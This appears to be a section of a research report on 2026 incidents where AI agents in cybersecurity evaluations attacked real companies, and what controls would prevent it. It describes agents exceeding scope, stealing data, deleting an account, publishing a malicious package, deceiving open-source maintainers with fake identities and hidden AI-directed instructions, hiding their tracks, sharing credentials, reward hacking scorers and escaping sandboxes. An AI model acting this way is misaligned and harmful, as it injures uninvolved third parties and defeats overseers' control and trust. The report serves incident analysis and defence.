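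Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Sol was a questionable choice because it had taken part in the attack. It left a lot of data out of an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it was lying to them but couldn't rule it out.

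These problems affect some of the published figures more than others. A simple text search of the records found 1,196 runs, close to the published count of about 1,200 communicating agents, so that count depends very little on Sol's judgement. The figure of 700 is less certain because deciding which of those agents had joined the attack required more interpretation.

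## What happened when outside evaluators' tests reached real systems?

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a cyber test that was supposed to be closed. Anthropic found that it had, in tests built by Irregular. The test machines had live internet access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about, so the agents did not need to break out to reach it. Five days after Anthropic published its findings, AISI reported that it had deliberately given agents internet access in a test and that some had used it to target people who had nothing to do with the test.

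### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic started its review on 23 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same company. Of the other two, one used Claude Mythos 5 and one used an internal research model. The models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training.

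The prompts told every agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where it could look for the flag. An agent that came across a real server therefore had reason to think, wrongly, that the server was part of the exercise, and had no instruction to leave it alone.

In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. It was in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which an AI agent had missed when searching the records in July. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else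 as serious. The wider search is better evidence than the first, which missed one of the four incidents, but it also relied on a model to judge what was serious.

### The company with the fictional company's name

The Opus 4.7 agents had to find the name of a particular user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name, whose web application was on the public internet.

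The agent noted that the website was real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded every user's email address (433 by its count), read the users' data and chat histories, and deleted one user's account. It lost access when the company's server stopped responding.

In July, Anthropic reported that the four runs had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, which it considered the most serious impact of the three incidents. The deletion did not become public until September.

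### A harmful package and two lost targets

The Mythos 5 agent harmed outsiders it had not targeted. The fictional company's documents mentioned a Python package that didn't exist, so the agent planned to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the session trying to register the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. After about 1,400 actions, it published the package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour.

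By then, 15 real systems had installed and run the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package did much less damage than 15 installations might otherwise have done. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another harmful package when the session timed out. Anthropic has published a transcript of this run, so outsiders can check its account.

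The internal research model was working on its task as intended until the test environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The agent then scanned about 9,000 targets in search of the missing machine and treated the systems it found near the old address as belonging to other participants in the exercise. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped after identifying the name of a real company. Anthropic first wrote in September that the agent had got into several systems, and corrected this a day later.

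The early Opus 4.6 agent accidentally broke its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a way onto the internet and into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its token budget.

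### Did all the cases at Irregular share one cause?

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same thing had happened with its models. The prompt had again said there was no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. According to OpenAI (2026), the model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August without naming the model or giving the number of runs. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was continuing.

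Meta's case became public in the same week. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

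A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters, in a story carried by Shepparton News, that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular claimed more broadly in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the later disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario.

In that scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name, and their background check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The prompt gave the model the name and the internal addresses of its simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain, which lacked several common protections.

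This matches the Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's, and apparently Meta's, but not the rest. Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A matching name played no part in the harmful package or the scan of 9,000 targets, and the January incident came from another challenge. All of them happened in the same test environment, which had internet access, contrary to the prompts. Irregular's claim is therefore correct if the "issue" is the open network, but not if it is a single scenario. Its post concentrates on the matching name, which makes the problem look narrower than it was.

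The companies also describe the network fault differently. Anthropic first attributed it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while Meta called it Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that some of its tests need controlled access to be realistic. It now plans to agree each test's set-up with the customer in writing. This suggests that the developers and Irregular had not been clear with each other about which tests had internet access.

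The number of victims is uncertain because the disclosures overlap. Irregular says models from several of its customers targeted the same domain, so the company that Opus 4.7 attacked was probably also OpenAI's victim, and perhaps Meta's. The Opus 4.7 transcript contains some evidence of this. The agent found accounts on the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

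Irregular adds that it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or data. Its customers are the AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the organisations that the models attacked.

### AISI's open cyber ranges

AISI's July test used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The agents had internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

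Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found nothing similar in the 44 runs of the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't separate incidents.

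OpenAI gives the fullest description of AISI's instructions to the agents, which were to act as security experts, take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain what the agents could or couldn't do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task. Unlike the agents in Irregular's tests, these agents were not falsely told that they were offline.

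AISI says internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but also that all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. Presumably agents in those evaluations could go online only for limited purposes. Willison (2026), who quotes the technical report AISI published with its announcement, was surprised that the agents in this case had no network restrictions.

### The attempt to plant code in a public project

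The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. The Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change containing malicious code, in an attempt to get into the range once the project adopted the change.

A maintainer has to approve such a change, so the agent tried to persuade one. It researched the project's two maintainers and emailed both under made-up identities. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the code. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might read them, and left a fake automated message to convince the next AI agent that the change had already been approved.

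A member of the public grew suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Someone then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used its second account to back up the denial, timing this to look like an independent opinion. It edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the change.

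Mythos 5 had behaved differently in Irregular's test, where Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents in any of the four incidents. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's tests, so the earlier incidents would have been a poor guide to what it might do on a different task.

AISI reported no evidence of real-world harm. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated more firmly that no harm had been caused. That seems right if harm means lasting damage to a system. But the agent deceived real people, took up their time and briefly controlled part of an environment that wasn't AISI's. AISI acknowledges that some actions had limited real-world effects, and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped an attack.

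### Accounts left for other agents

Agents in separate runs also found one another through the public internet. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub account credentials in a public place so that other agents taking the same test could use them. It later added instructions on how to work together. AISI confirms that later agents found and used what the first agent had left.

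GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently one of the models that acted out of scope. OpenAI reports that Sol used a GitHub access key that another developer's agent had left in public. That agent must have been Mythos 5, since AISI attributes out-of-scope actions to no other model. Sol used the key to check whether a system inside the range was fetching updates from outside. It also tried to get around limits on accounts and requests, and registered accounts with outside services. AISI counts all this as one out-of-scope action.

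In its second action, Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack material meant for software on the range. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server before AISI removed it. Sol was trying to attack the range in both cases and did not target any outside person or company, so its actions were much less serious than those of Mythos 5.

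The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shared files through a service on OpenAI's own network. In AISI's test, models from two developers came into contact through a public website.

### Who noticed, and when

| Test | Activity began | Who found it | When | When the affected parties were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | August | By 9 September |
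| Irregular, the three later Claude incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in its transcript review | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Irregular, OpenAI's model | Not disclosed | Irregular | By 29 July | By 4 August |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring | 28 July | By 4 August |

The Irregular incidents went unnoticed for months, although the evidence was in the transcripts. Once Anthropic looked, it found three of them within a day. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached by the end of the month had noticed anything. The third took longer to reach, but Anthropic had notified everyone affected by September.

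Irregular gives several reasons for missing the activity. It typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations for a developer. The incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary monitoring tools also flag the attacks the agent is supposed to carry out.

This explains why a tired log reviewer might miss an incident, but not why the prompts said the network was closed when nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic accepts part of the blame for both. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished, and that tests run by outside companies were the largest gap in its monitoring.

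AISI was much faster, but partly by luck. Its alert went off on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent had used to get past restrictions on GitHub. The malicious code had not set off any alarm there, and staff found the proposed change only when they began reading the agent's records, minutes after the alert. An agent that had never used the anonymity network might have continued for longer.

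AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI told OpenAI about Sol's part on 3 August, six days after the alert. Irregular had told OpenAI about its own incident only two days after hearing from Anthropic.

### Reviews since August

Anthropic and AISI both promised an independent review by METR. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an eight-week agreement with METR, which the two can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than the ones OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers. AISI was still working out the scope of its review in August. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case.

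AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked simulated outsiders there too, and models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The 17 actions AISI attributes to Mythos 5 are therefore weak evidence that the problem is confined to one model.

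## Did the task, the test environment or the model cause the breaches?

No single cause explains every breach. The breaches at Irregular were possible only because a network was open by mistake, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed one. Tasks that no model had solved led agents to OpenAI's message board, yet some agents in AISI's test targeted outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed to finish the task as intended. Models also behaved very differently in the same test, which neither the task nor the network explains.

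### What each organisation blames

In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is, it attributed them more to people setting up the tests badly than to the model itself behaving in ways its developers didn't want. Anthropic argued that its prompt had given Claude good reason to think that real systems were part of a simulation.

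By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and it now blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, where Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company still believes a properly closed network would have prevented all the incidents.

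The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stayed closer to the July view. It attributed the breaches to the evaluation supply chain rather than "four independent model failures", because one company had built all the tests.

Irregular doesn't believe that the attack on the domain with the matching name reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. It says the site was easy for most leading models to exploit.

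OpenAI accepts that its models misbehaved but attributes this to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal.

AISI gives a similar list for its own incident, including the faulty prompts that made the task look unsolvable in some runs. It says the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

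### How much does the open network explain?

Irregular's argument is mainly about ability, and breaking into a poorly protected site is indeed weak evidence of a model's skill. But it could still be evidence of which models are willing to attack a stranger, and Irregular doesn't report how often each one did. Several developers' models attacked the same site, so the fault probably isn't limited to one of them, though a shared fault is still a fault in the models.

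The open network also can't fully explain the breaches, because fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations led to an incident. The network made the attacks possible, but something else determined which agents carried them out.

Frustration is one possible cause, since the Opus 4.7 agent turned to the real company only after a long, unsuccessful attack on its intended target. But it doesn't fit the behavior of Mythos 5, which reached the real internet by about action 30 of 1,881 and decided to publish its harmful package by about action 70. The scenario itself may have prompted that decision, since Anthropic thinks publishing such a package may have been the intended solution.

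### Unsolved tasks and long runs

OpenAI's best evidence about impossible tasks comes from the message board. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of those tasks may be solvable. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers think 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. OpenAI counts 78% of the tasks as solved by models, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the count includes flags captured in other ways. The exact share matters less for explaining the breaches than for interpreting scores, because an agent that concludes its task is impossible can start looking for another way to pass even if it is wrong.

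Most agents with unsolved tasks apparently never joined the board. There were tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, then at least 4,400 had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents, with or without unsolved tasks, used the main board.

Agents were more likely to join when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The company gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. The higher rate of joining fits the persistence explanation, but it would also appear if agents that worked longer simply had more chances to come across the board.

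Agents also tend to run longer on tasks they don't solve, because an agent that solves its task can stop. The 93% figure therefore combines the effect of a hopeless task with the effect of having more time to find the board. OpenAI could separate the two by comparing agents that had worked for the same amount of time on solved and unsolved tasks, but it hasn't published that comparison.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

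Reward hacking means earning a score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI classifies the Hugging Face attack as reward hacking by agents looking for solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

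| Motive for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The two motives also overlap, since a record of another attempt might show how the scorer had treated it. The exact split is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that nearly all the agents wanted help with cheating.

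The benchmark's rules help explain the agents' interest in the scorer. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and knew about its judge. They soon found a shortcut to the flags but expected the judge to disqualify them for using it, and they broke into another company largely to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

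The agents often tried to deceive automated checks but rarely tried to deceive people. This fits reward hacking better than it fits a hidden plan of their own. Anthropic and AISI also concluded that their agents were pursuing their assigned tasks.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. In one task OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward.

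Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tool had no way to set one. The agent took control of its own machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI says cases like this also earned a reward.

OpenAI then examined a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kinds, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to collaborate through an official tool, and they continued to collaborate when that tool was switched off.

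These findings make the "rare confluence" explanation hard to accept. An attack on this scale was new, but the conditions behind it were fairly common at OpenAI by July. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure every training task can be solved as intended, so impossible tasks weren't unusual. Agents had also been using improvised message boards since May.

OpenAI showed that training rewarded some of the probing and that probing increased, but it hasn't trained the same model without those rewards, so the evidence doesn't prove that the rewards caused the attack. The explanation also may not apply to other developers. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records too, but that reasoning did not become more common during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

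### Other agents and instructions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. So a mistaken belief that the target was part of the test can't explain this attack, though it might explain some of Anthropic's incidents.

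Agents occasionally held back for ethical reasons. One refused to take part, and another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Both were using a machine that agents had broken into, so they applied their ethical concerns selectively. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which it tried to.

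Messages from other agents clearly helped the attack spread, since nearly all the agents already established on the board joined it. But breaches can also happen without such messages, as in all four of Anthropic's incidents, where each agent was working alone.

Instructions may matter more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its short research prompt with the instructions and harness from its products. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates or name the models it tested. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the new instructions may not explain the whole drop.

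Even so, such a large drop suggests that the behaviour isn't fixed in the model. It would still leave a problem in a test this large. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it took only one agent to find the access keys and share them with the others.

The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents treated this restriction mainly as an obstacle to getting a good score. It defined what counted as a solution, which is different from telling agents whose systems to leave alone. OpenAI's product instructions do encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

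Anthropic tested a clearer rule by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in its transcript, often after editing what it has seen. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between, and never without a reminder.

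Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The pattern suggests that instructions at the start of a long run could become much less effective. OpenAI's result suggests the opposite, because a product's standing instructions normally come at the start. The results may differ because of the models or because the researchers began at different points. Anthropic's replays started near harmful actions, when the model was already committed to its plan.

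### Did Claude know that its targets were real?

The three Claude models in Anthropic's July report responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems:

| Model | Response to the signs | What it did | What replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognised that the company was real but treated it as in scope | Continued the attack | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
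| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated | Published the package and used a security vendor's leaked credentials | Hints that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, but a flat statement mostly stopped it |
| Internal research model, one run | Investigated, concluded that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company's name | Stopped attacking that company | Stopped in only 5.5% of replays |

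Opus 4.7 identified the company as real and almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack it. This doesn't fit the July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulated ones.

Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but its reasoning then dismissed the concern. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the surrounding history, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

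Changing what the model said about its situation had little effect on its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic stated outright in an added line that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never took the original route to publishing. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

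This doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. In 19% of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated, tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity showed signs that it took the environment to be real. Anthropic treats these signs as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations, and it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. AISI could not establish when its own agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

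A false belief that the internet was simulated best explains the internal research model's behaviour, because the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. But it was also biased towards that belief. While investigating, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged the same evidence piece by piece.

### Why six runs can't establish a trend

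In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the most recent of the three models stopped after realising its target was real. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence, so nobody can tell whether Opus 4.7 would have stopped in the research model's situation. Four of the six runs involved the same model attacking the same company, and the other two models had one run each. Anthropic had also searched for runs that ended in a breach, so the six would not include a run in which Claude noticed the real internet and immediately left it alone.

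The replays also suggest that the research model stopped partly by luck. It gave up the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

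The fourth incident doesn't fit the trend either, because the early version of Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four models, tried to quit and couldn't. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The lack of a way to quit was probably an important cause of these two models' breaches.

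Comparisons on the same task are better evidence that the model matters. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate might be different on the real internet.

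Mythos 5 also did worst in AISI's original test, taking out-of-scope actions in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other models. These runs weren't fully independent, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left. AISI also doesn't say in its incident report whether the faulty prompts affected every model equally. But the task or the network alone can't easily explain why Mythos 5 did worst in both comparisons.

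### An experiment to separate the causes

Most of the existing experiments change one thing at a time or start partway through a run that has already gone wrong. A better experiment would run whole tasks inside a sealed simulation of the internet, with simulated outsiders, and randomly vary four conditions:

- whether the task has a solution
- whether the instructions clearly say which systems are off limits
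- whether the agent has a small or large budget
- whether it can exchange messages with other agents

These give 16 combinations, and researchers would test every model on each. If impossible tasks are the main cause, most models should attack outsiders more often when the task has no solution. If the model matters most, models should still differ widely on solvable tasks with clear instructions. If OpenAI's account is right, attacks will be common only when an impossible task, a large budget and messages from other agents occur together. To test the effect of the network, researchers could repeat the experiment with the simulated internet open in some runs and blocked in others.

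The experiment would have to be large. If an agent attacks an outsider in 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing all 16 combinations would therefore take 4,800 runs per model. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each combination would need about 30,000 runs, so the experiment can't directly measure behaviour as rare as the incidents at Irregular.

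To test the effect of training, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the tasks that rewarded out-of-bounds probing and one with those tasks repaired. The developer would then run both versions on the same tests.

If a model attacks simulated outsiders because it has correctly recognised the simulation, researchers learn little about what it would do to real ones. They could ask separate copies of the model to judge how real the environment looks, as Anthropic did, and compare only runs that look similarly real. This would reduce the problem, but it would not show what the model believed during the run.

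## Which controls would have prevented each failure?

Most of the breaches had several causes, so more than one control could have stopped each of them. The table pairs each failure with the control that addresses it most directly. Network controls matter most, because an agent can't attack outsiders it can't reach, however it interprets its situation.

| Failure | Where it happened | Most direct control | Main cost |
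|---|---|---|---|
| An indirect path to the internet through a shared service | OpenAI | Remove the service, or cut its own connection to the internet | Staff must install everything agents need in advance |
| An open connection that nobody had noticed | Irregular | Test every connection before each run | Time, when results are due within days |
| A fictional name that matched a real domain | Irregular | Recheck names before each run | A little staff time |
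| Internet access without stated limits | AISI | Approved destinations only, and explicit scope in the prompt | Less realism |
| Tasks that agents could not solve as intended, or believed they could not | OpenAI and AISI | Check each task before the test | Expert time, and perhaps the hardest tasks |
| An alert that did not stop a run | OpenAI | Authority to stop a run, and a duty to pause when in doubt | Good runs lost to false alarms |

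### The path through the package service

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring everything in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine. The extra barrier is useful, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them when it tried to reach the internet from there, but that agent got out through the package service instead.

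Stronger sandboxes for agents might not have helped on 19 July either. In the attack on OpenAI's own systems that day, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to break out of the package service's container and take over the machine it ran on. A rule that covers only the agents' sandboxes leaves such services unchanged, but a prompt kernel update would have fixed the flaw. Virtual machines also need more memory than containers, which adds up over tens of thousands of agents.

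OpenAI now uses two layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the whole cluster. The second layer is there because an agent that takes over its own machine may be able to change the rules set there. For the same reason, OpenAI has added controls to stop a compromised service from altering its own network limits.

Two layers help only if they don't share an exception, such as permission to contact the package service. The list of approved destinations therefore has to apply to the shared services as well as the agents. OpenAI's new rule for high-risk workloads covers this case by forbidding direct and indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks. That service is also shared, so the rule depends on the cache being secure.

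OpenAI eventually removed the package service from this research environment. Of all its changes, this one would most clearly have prevented the July attack, because every known route to the internet in that attack went through the service. Without the service, however, someone has to predict what software each test will need.

After the shared credential was removed, agents had a new message board working within days. To stop runs from exchanging messages, testers have to give each run its own storage, or no storage that other runs can read.

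Testers also have to delete what a run leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cyber security agency (CISA), recommends infrastructure that testers use once and discard, with communication between agents limited to intended channels. Testers then lose the convenience of a common store of software and have to rebuild more of the environment for every run.

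Two papers published since the incidents generalise the point about independent layers. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes "nested containment", which places the sandbox inside an outer boundary enforced by a separate system. The monitor and the stored evidence sit between the two, out of the agent's reach. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that a sandbox is better understood as a rule than as a place. The rule is that nothing may cross the boundary without a decision that the agent can't influence, and OpenAI's package service broke it. This rule is harder to apply than nested containment because it requires a complete list of everything that can cross, which OpenAI's engineers did not have.

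### Checking connections and names before each run

Someone could have caught the open connection at Irregular much more simply, by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before starting. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network before each evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model, and the key for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.

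Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, and it runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

A connection test takes minutes and a program can run it. An escape trial takes far longer, and one trial can easily miss a flaw that some agent will find during thousands of later runs. Anthropic therefore recommends extended trials before evaluations start. That may be difficult for Irregular, which has only a few days to return its results. The connection test alone would have caught the fault in Irregular's environment, so the short deadlines are a poor excuse for that failure, though they would be a better excuse for missing a subtle flaw.

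Configuration faults appear to be common. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. None of the misconfigurations led to a breach of an outside system, and Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August.

A name check at the design stage can go out of date as people register new domains, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run. Similar names are also a risk, because one model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name. Testers could use web addresses with reserved endings such as ".test", which nobody can register, but these would make a simulated company look less real. On a closed network, a matching name would have been harmless, so name checks are mainly useful for tests that need some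 internet access.

### Stating the scope and checking the task

AISI's prompt did not explain what the agents could do with their internet access, as OpenAI pointed out. Anthropic's practices call for each prompt to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits. They also require testers to word a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and never as a description ("You do not have internet access").

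The wording matters because an instruction still applies even if somebody has left a connection open, whereas a description can be false, as it was in Irregular's prompts.

Stating a test's scope clearly takes very little effort, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it greatly reduces attacks on outsiders. They also suggest that the effect can fade during a long run, so a clear scope can't replace a technical limit. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

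AISI could have enforced the missing instruction technically by limiting the agents' network access to approved destinations. If the agents needed tools, the network could have let them download those tools and nothing else. The agents would then have been unable to email the maintainers of an open-source project or open accounts on outside services. The test would also have been less realistic, because a real attacker can search the web and use any service on it. Irregular makes the same objection to closed networks in general.

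Both Anthropic and AISI now call for checks that a task is solvable, because unsolvable tasks encourage agents to look for other ways to pass. This is fairly easy to check on a cyber range, because the designers built the intended route and can follow it themselves. They also need to confirm that the prompt contains everything the agent needs, since the prompts in some of AISI's runs did not.

Removing impossible tasks is much harder for ExploitGym, because nobody knows which of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI could have left out the 198 that no model had solved, but doing so would probably have removed some of the problems that best distinguish the strongest models. Testers who want to keep such tasks can at least run them only where containment is strongest and give the agent a working way to give up.

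### Monitoring a test that consists of attacks

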